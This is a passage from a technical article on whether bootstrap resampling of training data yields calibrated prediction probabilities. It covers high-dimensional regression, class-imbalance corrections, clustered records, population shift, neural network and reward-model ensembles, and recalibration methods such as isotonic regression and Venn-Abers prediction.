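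Duplicate records in the pairs bootstrap make the replicates' weights vary much more than the weights of models trained on fresh samples of the same size. The precision of a least-squares weight depends roughly on how many more records than features there are. With 500 records and 250 features, the original data set has 250 more records than features, but a bootstrap sample has only about 316 distinct records, which is 66 more than the number of features. If the ratio of features to records is greater than about 0.632, a typical bootstrap sample has fewer distinct records than features, so least squares can't determine unique weights.

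This affects bootstrap frequencies too. For least squares with normally distributed features, El Karoui and Purdom prove that the pairs bootstrap overstates the variance of any weighted sum of the coefficients with weights fixed in advance. A new patient's predicted value is such a sum. Suppose a clinic predicts "ill" when this value is above a cut-off, and one patient's value is 1.645 standard errors above it. With the correct spread, 95 per cent of replicates would predict "ill". If the replicates' spread is 1.8 times too large, only about 82 per cent will. The frequency is then closer to 50 per cent than the replication probability it is meant to estimate.

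In their simulations, El Karoui and Purdom repaired the residual bootstrap for least squares by enlarging the residuals to the right variance. They repaired the pairs bootstrap by making the weights of the records vary less than in ordinary resampling, but the right amount of variation depends on how the features are distributed. At p/n = 0.5, the best value of their tuning parameter was 0.92, and using 0.95 instead was enough to overstate the variance by about 30 per cent.

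*Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) extends these results to classification. It derives formulas for the bootstrap variance in logistic regression and in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The results were qualitatively similar for both methods. Resampling is reliable if there are many records for each feature and unreliable otherwise.

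Clarté and colleagues found that in ridge regression with a very small penalty, the pairs bootstrap overstates the variance of the weights when there are somewhat more records than features, in agreement with El Karoui and Purdom. It understates the variance when there are more features than records. A larger penalty reduces the error but does not remove it. Clarté and colleagues did not test how often predictions with a given frequency were right.

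When a logistic regression has many features, its estimated weights tend to be too large. Zhao and Candès (2022), in *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, propose correcting for this by shrinking the weights, simulating new labels from the shrunken model, and refitting the model to each simulated data set.

Refitting on resamples can hide poor calibration. A logistic model's calibration slope is 1 if the model is well calibrated and below 1 if its predictions are too extreme. A model fitted by unpenalized maximum likelihood always has a slope of exactly 1 on its own training data, however badly it performs on new patients. A common method refits the model on bootstrap samples and corrects each slope for overfitting, but every slope is 1 before correction, so the corrected slopes vary too little. Takano, Nishida and colleagues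 (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, found that confidence intervals based on these slopes missed the true slope far too often, even in larger samples.

### Training sets with an altered class ratio

Resampling only changes how much weight each record has. It can't add a kind of patient that the training set lacks, or show that another kind is overrepresented.

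Analysts sometimes make a training set unrepresentative on purpose. Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 100,000 patients have a disease, a base rate of 1 per cent. A model could be right 99 per cent of the time by calling everyone healthy, so the analyst uses undersampling, keeping all 1,000 ill patients but only a random 1,000 of the 99,000 healthy ones. The model then learns from data in which half the patients are ill, so its probabilities of illness are much too high for the hospital.

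If the analyst keeps a share β of the healthy patients, the odds of illness in the training set are 1/β times too high. Multiplying the model's odds by β corrects this. In terms of probabilities, if the model gives p_s, the corrected value is

p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1).

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, attribute this version of the formula to a 2015 paper by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. In the hospital example, β is 1,000/99,000, or 1/99.

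| Probability from the balanced training set | Corrected for a 1% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 0.083 |
| 0.95 | 0.161 |
| 0.98 | 0.331 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 |

A value of 0.9 from the balanced model therefore means that the patient is probably healthy. The table also shows that small differences near 1 greatly change the corrected probability. If the value is the vote share of 100 replicates, one more vote raises it from 0.98 to 0.99 and the corrected probability from a third to a half. Another vote raises both to 1.

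The formula works only if p_s is the correct label probability for the balanced population. It can't turn a replication probability into a label probability. For example, if every replicate of a linear classifier predicts "ill", the bootstrap frequency is 1 and stays 1 after correction, whatever the base rate.

Phelps and colleagues argue that the formula is unsuitable for balanced random forests, in which each tree gets a bootstrap sample of the rare class and an equally large random sample of the common one. The formula assumes that every ill patient is in the training data. But 1,000 draws with replacement from the hospital's 1,000 ill patients yield only about 632 different people, while 1,000 from its 99,000 healthy patients yield about 995. Ill patients therefore make up 39 per cent of the different people in each tree's data, not 50 per cent.

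If the features had no connection with the disease and duplicates had no effect, about 39 per cent of the trees would vote "ill". The formula would convert this to 0.64 per cent, but the correct answer is 1 per cent. In practice, duplicates can also affect where a tree splits, which Phelps and colleagues did not examine.

In an ordinary random forest, the analyst undersamples once and then draws bootstrap samples from the result. The bootstrap leaves out the same share of rare and common records, so this objection does not apply. But Phelps and colleagues found that the formula still gave poor results. They trained forests to predict wildfires in part of Alberta, where only 0.06 per cent of the training records contained a fire, and added up the corrected probabilities to get the expected number of fires in later years. This total should not depend much on the forest's settings, but the highest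 total was over 40 per cent above the lowest.

Phelps and colleagues traced part of this to the steepness of the formula near 1. In a simulation with β = 0.03, the highest prediction was 0.952 for a forest that considered two features at each split and 0.984 for one that considered ten. The correction changed these to 0.373 and 0.649. In their simulations, fully grown trees also overestimated the rare class by as much as 23 per cent. Other versions of the wildfire model sometimes erred in the opposite direction, so a fixed adjustment would not be safe. They recommend fitting the correction to labelled data instead.

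### Several records from the same patient

The ordinary bootstrap treats records as independent. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 records, 50 from each of 20 patients, and any two records from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. A patient's fiftieth record then adds much less information than the first record from a new patient.

Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which such grouping increases the variance of a mean. With m records per patient and a within-patient correlation of ρ, it is

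1 + ρ(m − 1).

In this example the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 49 = 25.5. The true standard error is therefore √25.5, or about five, times the bootstrap estimate from resampling single records. The 1,000 records give only as much information about the mean as 39 independent ones.

An error of this size makes high frequencies nearly meaningless. If a population is exactly at the threshold between two predictions, the frequency should exceed 95 per cent for one class or the other in about 10 per cent of training sets. With a standard error five times too small, this happens in about 74 per cent, so most clinics would see near-unanimous replicates even though the evidence favoured neither class.

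Milder grouping also makes intervals less reliable. Anglin simulated a test set of texts by 5 to 50 people, with about 30 texts per person. The within-person correlation was about 0.11, and the model was right 90 per cent of the time. Intervals that treated the texts as independent covered the true value only about 65 per cent of the time. Anglin calculated these intervals with a standard formula instead of the bootstrap, but resampling single texts also wrongly treats them as independent. With about three texts per person, a bootstrap that resampled single texts covered the true value about 92 per cent of the time.

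A similar problem may have affected a study of neural networks that predict how atoms interact. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) reports that networks trained on bootstrap samples were overconfident. It suggests this happened because the training data consisted of successive snapshots from the same simulations. Leaving out a snapshot makes little difference if the sample still includes almost identical ones.

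Checking the frequencies on out-of-bag records would not reveal the mistake. The probability that a bootstrap sample misses all 50 of a patient's records is about e^−50, or practically zero, so each replicate has been trained on other records from the same patients the clinic tests it on. Resampling whole patients avoids this overlap.

The fivefold error applies if the clinic uses the model to draw conclusions about new patients. Anglin notes that a model can legitimately learn the habits of particular people if it will only classify those same people.

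### Selection and later change in the population

Even a large sample of independent records can give misleading bootstrap frequencies if it comes from a different population than the one the model is used on. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of patients referred because of symptoms, and 80 per cent of them are ill. It trains the majority rule on these records and uses it to screen the general public, of whom only 20 per cent are ill. The share of ill patients in the bootstrap samples centres on 80 per cent with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so every replicate predicts "ill". The bootstrap frequency is therefore 100 per cent, although the prediction is wrong for 80 per cent of the people screened.

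Changes after training can have the same effect. Suppose the ten-patient clinic buys a new machine whose readings are three units higher. On the old machine, a healthy patient with a reading of 3.9 would have had a frequency of 0.24 for "ill". On the new one, the same patient has a reading of 6.9 and a frequency of 0.92, so the replicates agree more than before, but on the wrong diagnosis.

Agreement can also be high far outside the range of the training data. The clinic's highest reading was 9.5, and its four highest readings all came from ill patients. A new patient with a reading of 20 would still have a frequency of 99.5 per cent for "ill".

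Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, compared the variation between training samples with variation from other sources. They trained models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied them all to the same 100 patients from a hospital in Leuven. To get large enough training sets, they generated synthetic patients from real records. For every version of the model, they drew 100 training sets of each of three sizes.

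They first kept the model and the population fixed, so that only the training sample varied. They then also varied three other things:

- the modelling method, with 33 versions that included logistic regression and random forests
- the definition of certain measurements and the treatment of missing values, with six versions
- the hospital that supplied the training data, with a choice of Leuven, Rome or Malmö

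Combining these gave 594 versions, and so 59,400 models for each training set size. For each patient, Barreñada and colleagues calculated the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the estimated risks. They also counted how many models disagreed with the majority about whether the risk was at least 10 per cent, a common threshold for treatment decisions.

| What varied | Training patients | Average width of the 95% range | Average share of models that disagreed with the majority |
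|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 400 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Training sample only | 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% |
| All four sources | 10,000 | 0.39 | 11% |

With 10,000 patients, models that differed only in their training sample almost always led to the same decision. Resampling the training set imitates only this variation, so it would have made the risks look nearly certain. The other three sources of variation made the average range of predicted risks almost ten times as wide, and for one patient the range was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. More data hardly reduced the disagreement from all four sources, which was already 12 per cent with 400 patients.

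These figures do not show how much of the variation came from the choice of hospital, because the average combines it with the other choices. They also measure disagreement, not error. They are probably too low as a measure of what resampling misses, because Barreñada and colleagues used the same six features throughout and think their data understate the differences in measurement and between populations.

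Disagreement among the replicates may not reveal that the population has changed. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) tested a detector that relies on disagreement, using streams of data that changed several times. The detector retrains copies of an ensemble on different batches of unlabelled data and compares how much their members disagree. With decision trees, it performed poorly on nearly all the streams because the signal was often too weak or too noisy. It worked better with neural networks.

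Uncertainty estimates from neural networks do not always rise when the test data differ from the training data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared several methods that combine the predictions of multiple networks, none of them a bootstrap. When the test data shifted towards the tails of the distribution, the epistemic uncertainty rose substantially on one of three data sets and changed little or not at all on the other two.

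## Does resampling the training data give neural networks calibrated uncertainty?

There is little evidence that resampling the training data gives neural networks calibrated uncertainty. Networks trained on bootstrap samples have usually given no better probabilities for single inputs than networks trained on all the records, and sometimes worse ones. Resampling has helped more with predicting several outcomes together.

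A neural network computes its predictions using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each meant to reduce the error on a small batch of records. The order of the batches is also random. A number called the seed determines all these random choices.

Two networks trained on the same records with different seeds end up with different weights. Many combinations of weights fit the training data about equally well, and the starting point affects which one training reaches, so the two networks give different predictions for some inputs. Training the clinic's majority rule or an ordinary decision tree on the same records gives the same result every time, so those methods need the bootstrap to produce any variety. For networks, the bootstrap adds to the variety that seeds already produce, but it leaves about 37 per cent of the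 distinct records out of each network's training data.

Classification networks output a probability for each class, so researchers usually average these probabilities instead of counting votes. Averaging pulls the result towards the middle, as it did for the two doctors, but this often helps because single networks tend to be overconfident.

### Deep ensembles and the missing records

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several networks, five by default, each on the whole training set with a different seed, and averaging their outputs. They argued that bagging is a good way to add variety when a learner has no randomness of its own, but that networks already vary enough and usually perform better with more data. In their experiments, bagging made the results worse.

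The records missing from each resample can't fully explain why bootstrapped ensembles do no better than simpler ones. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the number of distinct records, and the bootstrapped ensembles still had no advantage. Nixon and colleagues also questioned whether random variation in the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning at all.

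Deep ensembles have generally been well calibrated. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that ensembles were better calibrated than their individual members when the test images differed from the training images. It is less clear that disagreement between the networks is the reason. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* reports that a single larger network can match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and its robustness to changes in the data.

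### Predicting one patient or several

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that the evidence against bootstrapping comes from too narrow a test. Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles and data with little noise, and they scored predictions for one input at a time.

Suppose two new patients have identical readings. An ensemble gives each a 0.5 probability of being ill if every network predicts 0.5, or if half the networks predict 0 and half predict 1. Checking predictions one patient at a time can't distinguish these ensembles, but the probability that both patients are ill is 0.25 if the networks all predict 0.5 and 0.5 if they are split. If one patient turns out to be ill, the split ensemble's probability that the other is ill rises to 1, while the unanimous ensemble's stays at 0.5. Joint predictions matter when a decision-maker learns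 from each outcome before making the next decision.

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared three kinds of ensemble. In the plain ensemble, the networks differ only in their starting weights. The prior ensemble also adds to each network's output its own random function, which stays fixed during training, so the networks' predictions still differ where there are few data. The resampled ensemble keeps these random functions and also varies the training data between networks.

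The contrast between plain and resampled ensembles is sharpest in linear regression. A given dataset has only one best-fitting line, so every model in a plain ensemble is identical and the ensemble shows no uncertainty. Each model in the resampled ensemble is fitted after adding fresh random noise to the recorded outcomes. If this noise matches the real noise at every input, and the analyst's prior assumptions are right, an unlimited number of these models would have exactly the correct Bayesian distribution.

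The prior ensemble can't generally give calibrated uncertainty. In any direction in feature space, the variance between its models is proportional to the square of the correct variance, so a single scale factor can correct it only if the correct variance is the same in every direction. If the correct variance differs by a factor of 17 between two directions, the ensemble's differs by a factor of about 300.

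Dwaracherla and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the mismatch between the prior ensemble and the correct distribution, provided that the ensemble has the right average:

½ Σᵢ ln[(1 + Tγ̄)/(1 + Tγᵢ)].

Here T is the number of records, γᵢ is the signal-to-noise ratio in direction i, and γ̄ is the average of these ratios. The mismatch is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only when two distributions are the same. With 100 records and two directions, the limit is 0 if both ratios are 1, and 0.79 if they are 1.9 and 0.1.

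Resampling should therefore help when some inputs are much noisier than others. A hospital might have such data if biopsies confirm some diagnoses and others are educated guesses. To test this on classifiers, Dwaracherla and colleagues used artificial problems and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made some classes noisier by changing a quarter of their training labels. They randomly dropped records from each network's data rather than drawing ordinary bootstrap samples. Each record had a 50 per cent chance of being dropped in the artificial problems and a 10, 25 or 50 per cent chance on CIFAR-10.

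The table shows what resampling added to an ensemble that already had prior functions.

| Test | Single predictions | Joint predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial problems, settings tuned for each | No clear change | No clear change |
| Artificial problems, one setting for all | No clear change | Better |
| Artificial problems, one class with noisy labels | No clear change | Better |
| CIFAR-10, original labels | Little change, worse at 50% dropped | No gain, worse at 50% dropped |
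| CIFAR-10, five classes with noisy labels | Better at 10% dropped | Better at 10% and 25% dropped |

So the reply's argument holds for joint predictions, but its results largely confirm the earlier finding for single predictions, which calibration usually refers to. The one clear improvement in single predictions came from dropping far fewer records than the bootstrap does, and the evidence for it is five repetitions with deliberately damaged labels.

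The effect of resampling also depends on ensemble size. In another CIFAR-10 test, in which 1 per cent of the images had random labels, resampling sometimes made single predictions worse in small ensembles and began to help in larger ones. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a fixed strength for the prior functions in this test, so a tuned ensemble might have gained less from resampling. Someone who can train only five networks has little reason to resample.

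### How much of the disagreement comes from the data?

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much of the disagreement between bootstrapped networks comes from the resampled data and how much from the seeds. They define uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability p of illness is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy of a predicted probability is 0 when the probability is 0 or 1 and highest when it is 0.5. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If all the networks give the same probability, even 0.5, the estimate is 0.

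To separate the two sources, Jain and Bates trained several networks with different seeds on each of several resampled data sets. Here is a small version for one patient.

| | One seed | Another seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Bootstrap sample B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

1. The average of all four predictions is 0.65, which has an entropy of 0.6474.
2. The averages for the two samples, 0.7 and 0.6, have an average entropy of 0.6419.
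3. The four separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.5479.
4. The data part is 0.6474 − 0.6419 = 0.0055. It measures how much the prediction changes with the sample once the seeds have averaged out.
5. The seed part is 0.6419 − 0.5479 = 0.0940. It measures how much the networks disagree when they share the same sample.

The two parts add up to the full bootstrap estimate of 0.0995. In this example the data part is only 6 per cent of the seed part.

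Jain and Bates prove that the full estimate is asymptotically correct. As the number of records grows, its ratio to the Bayesian epistemic uncertainty approaches 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, both approach the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), so a given spread between models counts for about 13 times as much at p = 0.98 as at p = 0.5. The proof requires several conditions:

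- The records are independent draws from one population.
- Some setting of the weights gives exactly the true label probabilities, which are never 0 or 1.
- The data can distinguish that setting from every other one.
- Training finds the best fit, or comes extremely close, on the original data and on every resample.
- The predictions change smoothly with the weights, and the Bayesian prior does not rule out the true setting.

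Further technical conditions keep extreme predictions from dominating the averages. Jain and Bates acknowledge that some of the requirements are doubtful for neural networks. For example, swapping two units inside a network along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions, so the data can never determine a unique set of weights.

The conditions also weaken the link between the theorem and deep ensembles. If training always found the single best fit, the seed would hardly matter, and nearly all the uncertainty would be in the data part. In Jain and Bates's experiments, the seed part was larger every time, so the theorem covers a situation quite unlike theirs.

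Jain and Bates tested four tasks. They trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For news articles, they adapted a small pretrained language model. For photographs of skin lesions, they trained a small network on features from an existing image model. The main experiments used Dirichlet weights, which give every record some weight. They repeated three tasks with the ordinary bootstrap, which leaves some records out.

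| Task | Training records | Data part ÷ seed part, Dirichlet weights | Data part ÷ seed part, ordinary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | not tested |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Each ratio is the slope of a line fitted through the test inputs. A ratio of 0.11 means that about 10 per cent of the total comes from the data, and a ratio of 0.66 means that about 40 per cent does.

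The data part may be slightly smaller than these figures suggest, because Jain and Bates averaged over 25 seeds per sample (10 for ImageNet), which leaves some seed noise in the averages. If each network had its own seed and the data had no effect, the ratio would still be about 1/25, or 0.04, and about 0.10 for ImageNet.

The skin-lesion task had by far the fewest records, but a shortage of data doesn't fully explain its high ratio. When Jain and Bates cut CIFAR-10 to 2,500 images, the ratio rose only from 0.11 to 0.21. The two highest ratios come from tasks that reused an existing model. Except for newly added layers, all the networks in those tasks had the same starting point, which probably reduced the seed part.

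A deep ensemble trained on the full data had an epistemic uncertainty between 84 and 98 per cent of the seed part, depending on the task, and ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order. A practitioner can therefore skip the bootstrap and still get most of what this estimate measures, with more accurate networks. Single networks trained on the full data were right 83 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 55 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 80 and 51 per cent for those trained on the reweighted data. Accuracy fell even though Dirichlet weights leave no record out, which fits Nixon and colleagues' finding that missing records are not the only problem.

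These results don't measure calibration, because Jain and Bates did not check how often predictions with a given probability were right. When all the networks agree, the data part and the seed part are both 0, even if the networks are wrong.

### What averaging leaves behind

Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners who want less uncertainty may do better to train more networks than to collect more data. This is good advice for a small ensemble, but it has a limit. If M networks learn from the same records, the variance of their average prediction is

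data variance + seed variance/M.

Averaging more networks shrinks only the seed term. With the ordinary bootstrap on CIFAR-10, the data term is about a quarter of the seed term for a single network. The two terms are about equal with four networks, and the data term is six times larger with 25. The data can therefore account for a minor share of the disagreement between single networks but most of the remaining uncertainty in their average.

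This formula comes from *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022). The paper introduces a bootstrap that keeps every training record, for networks that predict a number, such as a hormone level.

1. Train M networks on all the records with different seeds. Each network outputs a predicted value and an estimate of the noise around it. Save a copy of each network some time before its training ends.
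2. For each network, simulate a new outcome for every record by adding random noise of the estimated size to the predicted value.
3. Go back to the saved copy and repeat the last part of its training with the simulated outcomes.
4. Compare each network's original prediction with its retrained one. The average squared difference estimates the data variance.

Retraining from a copy saved late in training keeps the network close to its original solution, so the change reflects the new outcomes rather than a new random seed. If the repeated part is 30 per cent of training, training ten networks and retraining each one once takes as much compute as training 13 networks. The ensemble's predictions are as accurate as before, because the retrained copies are used only to measure uncertainty.

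Sluijterman and colleagues prove that their 95 per cent intervals contain the true average outcome at least 95 per cent of the time. The proof assumes that the errors from the data and from the seeds are independent, normally distributed and average zero, and that retraining on simulated outcomes reproduces the variation between real samples. In their experiments, the intervals were significantly better than those of standard deep ensembles.

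This is the best case for bootstrapping neural networks, but it doesn't apply to classification. The method needs separate estimates of the outcome and the noise, while a classifier outputs only probabilities. Sluijterman and colleagues say the main challenge for classifiers is to calibrate those probabilities.

### Bias that looks like noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, dispute the assumption that errors centre on the truth. They argue that common estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete" because they leave out bias and usually cover only one of the two sources of variance, the data or the training procedure.

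To show the effect of bias, they simulated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and flattens out on the right. The data had almost no noise on the left and much more on the right. They trained a deep ensemble in which each network predicted both the curve and the size of the noise. Regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its data, made all the networks smooth over the rapid oscillations. Because the networks agreed with one another, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low in the region where their predictions were wrong.

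The error appeared in the noise estimate instead. A network learns the noise from the gaps between its predictions and the recorded outcomes, and these gaps include its own error. In this simulation, the true noise at x = 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.04. If the fitted curve is off by 0.5 there, the network will learn a standard deviation of about 0.5. A user would conclude that the outcome was unpredictable and that more data would not help, although a better model could predict it almost perfectly.

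The objection about variance is easier to answer. Jain and Bates's full estimate and Sluijterman and colleagues' interval both include variation from the data and the seeds. Bias is harder to address because a bootstrap would have left the fit to the oscillating curve equally smooth, just as it left the linear classifier with a single cut-off.

### Language models and reward models

There seem to be no published calibration figures from 2025 or 2026 for language models or reward models trained on bootstrap samples. One likely reason is the compute required, since each replicate of a language model would need its own training run. Reward models, which developers use to train language models, take less compute to train. They learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer.

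The most relevant comparison is *RewardUQ* (2026), which tested four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two were ensembles, and none resampled the data, although the paper cites two earlier works that combined different seeds with bootstrapped data sets.

The reward models learned from about 62,000 comparisons and then predicted the preferred answers in another data set. At the two model sizes tested for calibration, all four methods had an expected calibration error below 0.1. The smaller models were slightly overconfident when they gave a clear preference. The methods scored similarly partly because the experimenters had already discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 on validation data. The starting model mattered more than the method. Ensembles built on a fixed language model did much better if that model had already been trained to judge answers.

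Reward models can disagree widely even without resampling. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons. They shared one fixed language model and differed only in a small, separately trained final layer. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. Some of this spread may be harmless. A reward model learns only from comparisons, so adding the same constant to all its scores changes none of its preferences, and *RewardUQ* warns that such shifts can inflate the apparent uncertainty.

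Developers may also have to preserve the disagreement deliberately. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains all of its ensemble's final layers on the same sample of comparisons, and penalises each layer for moving far from its own random starting weights so that they do not all converge on one solution. The spread of their predictions then depends partly on the size of the penalty, which is another reason to check that spread against real preferences before reading it as a probability.

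Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied groups of similar language models, many of which differed only in their random seeds. Single models were already well calibrated at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Recalibrating 45 of them lowered their average log loss, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.34 per cent.

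Much epistemic uncertainty remained despite good calibration. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the avoidable part of a model's loss in two. Combining several models removes the visible part, which reflects their disagreement, but not the invisible part, which comes from errors they share. Their fitted curves for the publicly available model families imply that a model with ten times as many weights has 24 to 37 per cent less visible loss and 42 to 53 per cent less invisible loss. The visible part therefore makes up a growing share of the avoidable loss as models get larger, though the exact share depends on an estimate of the lowest loss any model could achieve.

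Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models that shared the early part of their training and then continued separately. Models that shared more of their training disagreed less. This is a problem for bootstrapping a language model by resampling only the data for its final round of training, which is the method that takes the least compute. All the replicates would share the errors from the earlier training.

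The closest recent use of the bootstrap avoids retraining the language model. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) describes a system that answers database queries with a combination of models and uses a fitted curve to convert a model's scores into probabilities. One version of the system resamples the labelled examples used to fit the curve and fits 100 new curves, which takes roughly 100 times as much computation as fitting one. The spread between the curves indicates how uncertain the conversion is at each score, which is most useful when there are very few labelled examples.

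## Can held-out labels correct the frequencies?

Held-out labels can correct bootstrap frequencies that are too high or too low as label probabilities, if the labelled records come from the population on which the model will be used. They can't distinguish between patients with the same frequency, and they often improve a well-tuned forest only slightly.

The clinic that always predicts the more common diagnosis can easily correct its frequency. With 1,000 records, 99.9 per cent of its replicates predict "ill", but only 55 per cent of patients are ill. If the clinic follows another 200 patients, about 110 will be ill, and it can report 0.55 instead of 0.999. Learning a map from frequencies to observed rates is called recalibration.

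The replicates must not have trained on the records used to learn the map, or the map would make them look far more accurate than they are. In the ten-patient clinic, the patient with a reading of 4.7 was ill. Every replicate that trained on this record predicts "ill" for the same reading. Among replicates that did not, the frequency of "ill" is only 0.07, because the next two nearest patients were healthy.

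### Fitting a curve or a staircase

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. If f is the frequency of "ill", the corrected probability is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(af + b)).

The analyst chooses the numbers a and b that give the held-out labels the highest probability. Fitting two numbers takes few records, but the curve may have the wrong shape. John Platt designed it for support vector machines, whose scores have no upper or lower limit, whereas frequencies lie between 0 and 1. Shaker and Hüllermeier point out that the curve can't leave frequencies unchanged, even when they are already calibrated. With a = 4 and b = −2, for example, it keeps 0.5 at 0.5 but changes 0 to 0.12 and 1 to 0.88.

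Beta calibration, a later method, fits three numbers:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a ln f − b ln(1 − f) + c.

Beta calibration leaves every frequency unchanged when its parameters are a = b = 1 and c = 0. For any positive a and b, a unanimous vote's frequency stays at 0 or 1 unless the analyst first moves it slightly towards 0.5.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the observed rate never falls as the frequency rises. It fits the staircase with the smallest squared error. Suppose the clinic has six held-out patients, in order of frequency:

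| Frequency of "ill" | Diagnosis | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | healthy | 0 |
| 0.30 | ill | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | healthy | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | ill | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | ill | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | healthy | 0.67 |

1. Write the diagnoses as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.
2. The second value is higher than the third, so replace both with their average, 0.5.
3. The fifth value is higher than the sixth, so replace both with 0.5. The list is now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5.
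4. The fourth value is now higher than the two after it. Replace all three with the average of their diagnoses, 2/3.
5. The values no longer fall anywhere, so stop.

A new patient with a frequency of 0.9 would get a probability of 0.67. The staircase can take any rising shape, but each step may be estimated from very few labels. The probability of 0 in the first row, for example, comes from a single healthy patient.

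The flat steps also give the same probability to patients with different frequencies. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, describes a variant called centred isotonic regression, which connects the centres of the steps with sloping lines, so that most of these patients get different probabilities.

### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction shows how much the estimate depends on a single label. It fits the staircase twice for each new patient, once with the patient labeled healthy and once with the patient labeled ill.

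For the new patient with a frequency of 0.9, if we add a healthy diagnosis to the six records, the top step averages two ill and two healthy patients, so the first probability, p₀, is 0.50. If we add an ill diagnosis instead, it averages three ill patients and one healthy patient, so the second probability, p₁, is 0.75. When the same held-out records stay on the step under either label, the two probabilities differ by 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of those records. The difference is 0.25 with three records and 0.01 with 99.

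According to *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (2026), the method guarantees that the probability computed with the patient's true label is perfectly calibrated if the records are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable.

Once the new patient is added with the true label, the clinic has seven records, and the value of each step is the share of ill patients on it. The new patient is equally likely to be any of the seven, so a new patient on a step with a value of 0.75 is ill with probability 0.75.

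The clinic doesn't know the true label, so it can't tell which of the two numbers has the guarantee. It does know that, over many patients, the share who are ill should lie between the average p₀ and the average p₁. The interval may not contain an individual patient's true probability, although *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes this as guaranteed. If half the patients with a certain frequency have a 0.9 probability of being ill and the other half 0.1, the interval will shrink towards 0.5 as records accumulate and contain neither value.

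Many users need a single number, and a common choice is

p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

In the example this gives 0.75/1.25 = 0.60, slightly closer to one half than the midpoint of 0.625. But Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) warn in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that a guarantee for a pair of probabilities may not hold for a single probability computed from the pair. A version that repeats the method on several splits of the data and merges the results also loses the guarantee, although it has been accurate in experiments.

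### Calibrating on out-of-bag records

Setting labelled records aside for recalibration leaves fewer for training. Bagging can avoid this because each record is missing from about 37 per cent of the bootstrap samples. For each record, the analyst counts votes only from the replicates that did not train on it. Every record can then be used both to train the models and to recalibrate the frequencies.

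Each out-of-bag frequency comes from only about a third of the replicates. With 100 trees, about 37 vote on each record, so a frequency of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.03. This extra noise makes a high out-of-bag frequency a weaker sign of illness than the same frequency from the whole forest. The map therefore tends to pull the whole forest's frequencies too far towards the middle. Training more trees reduces this problem.

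The mismatch also breaks the Venn-Abers guarantee, because the full forest votes on new patients but only some of its trees vote on each calibration record. To restore the guarantee, the analyst can pick a training record at random, remove it from the calibration data, and let only the trees trained without it vote on the new patient. However, this excludes about two thirds of the trees from the prediction.

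An earlier experiment that Shaker and Hüllermeier cite compared the two sources of calibration data on 22 two-class data sets. It used forests of 300 trees and ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. One version set aside a third of the training records for calibration, and the other used out-of-bag records with the random-record rule.

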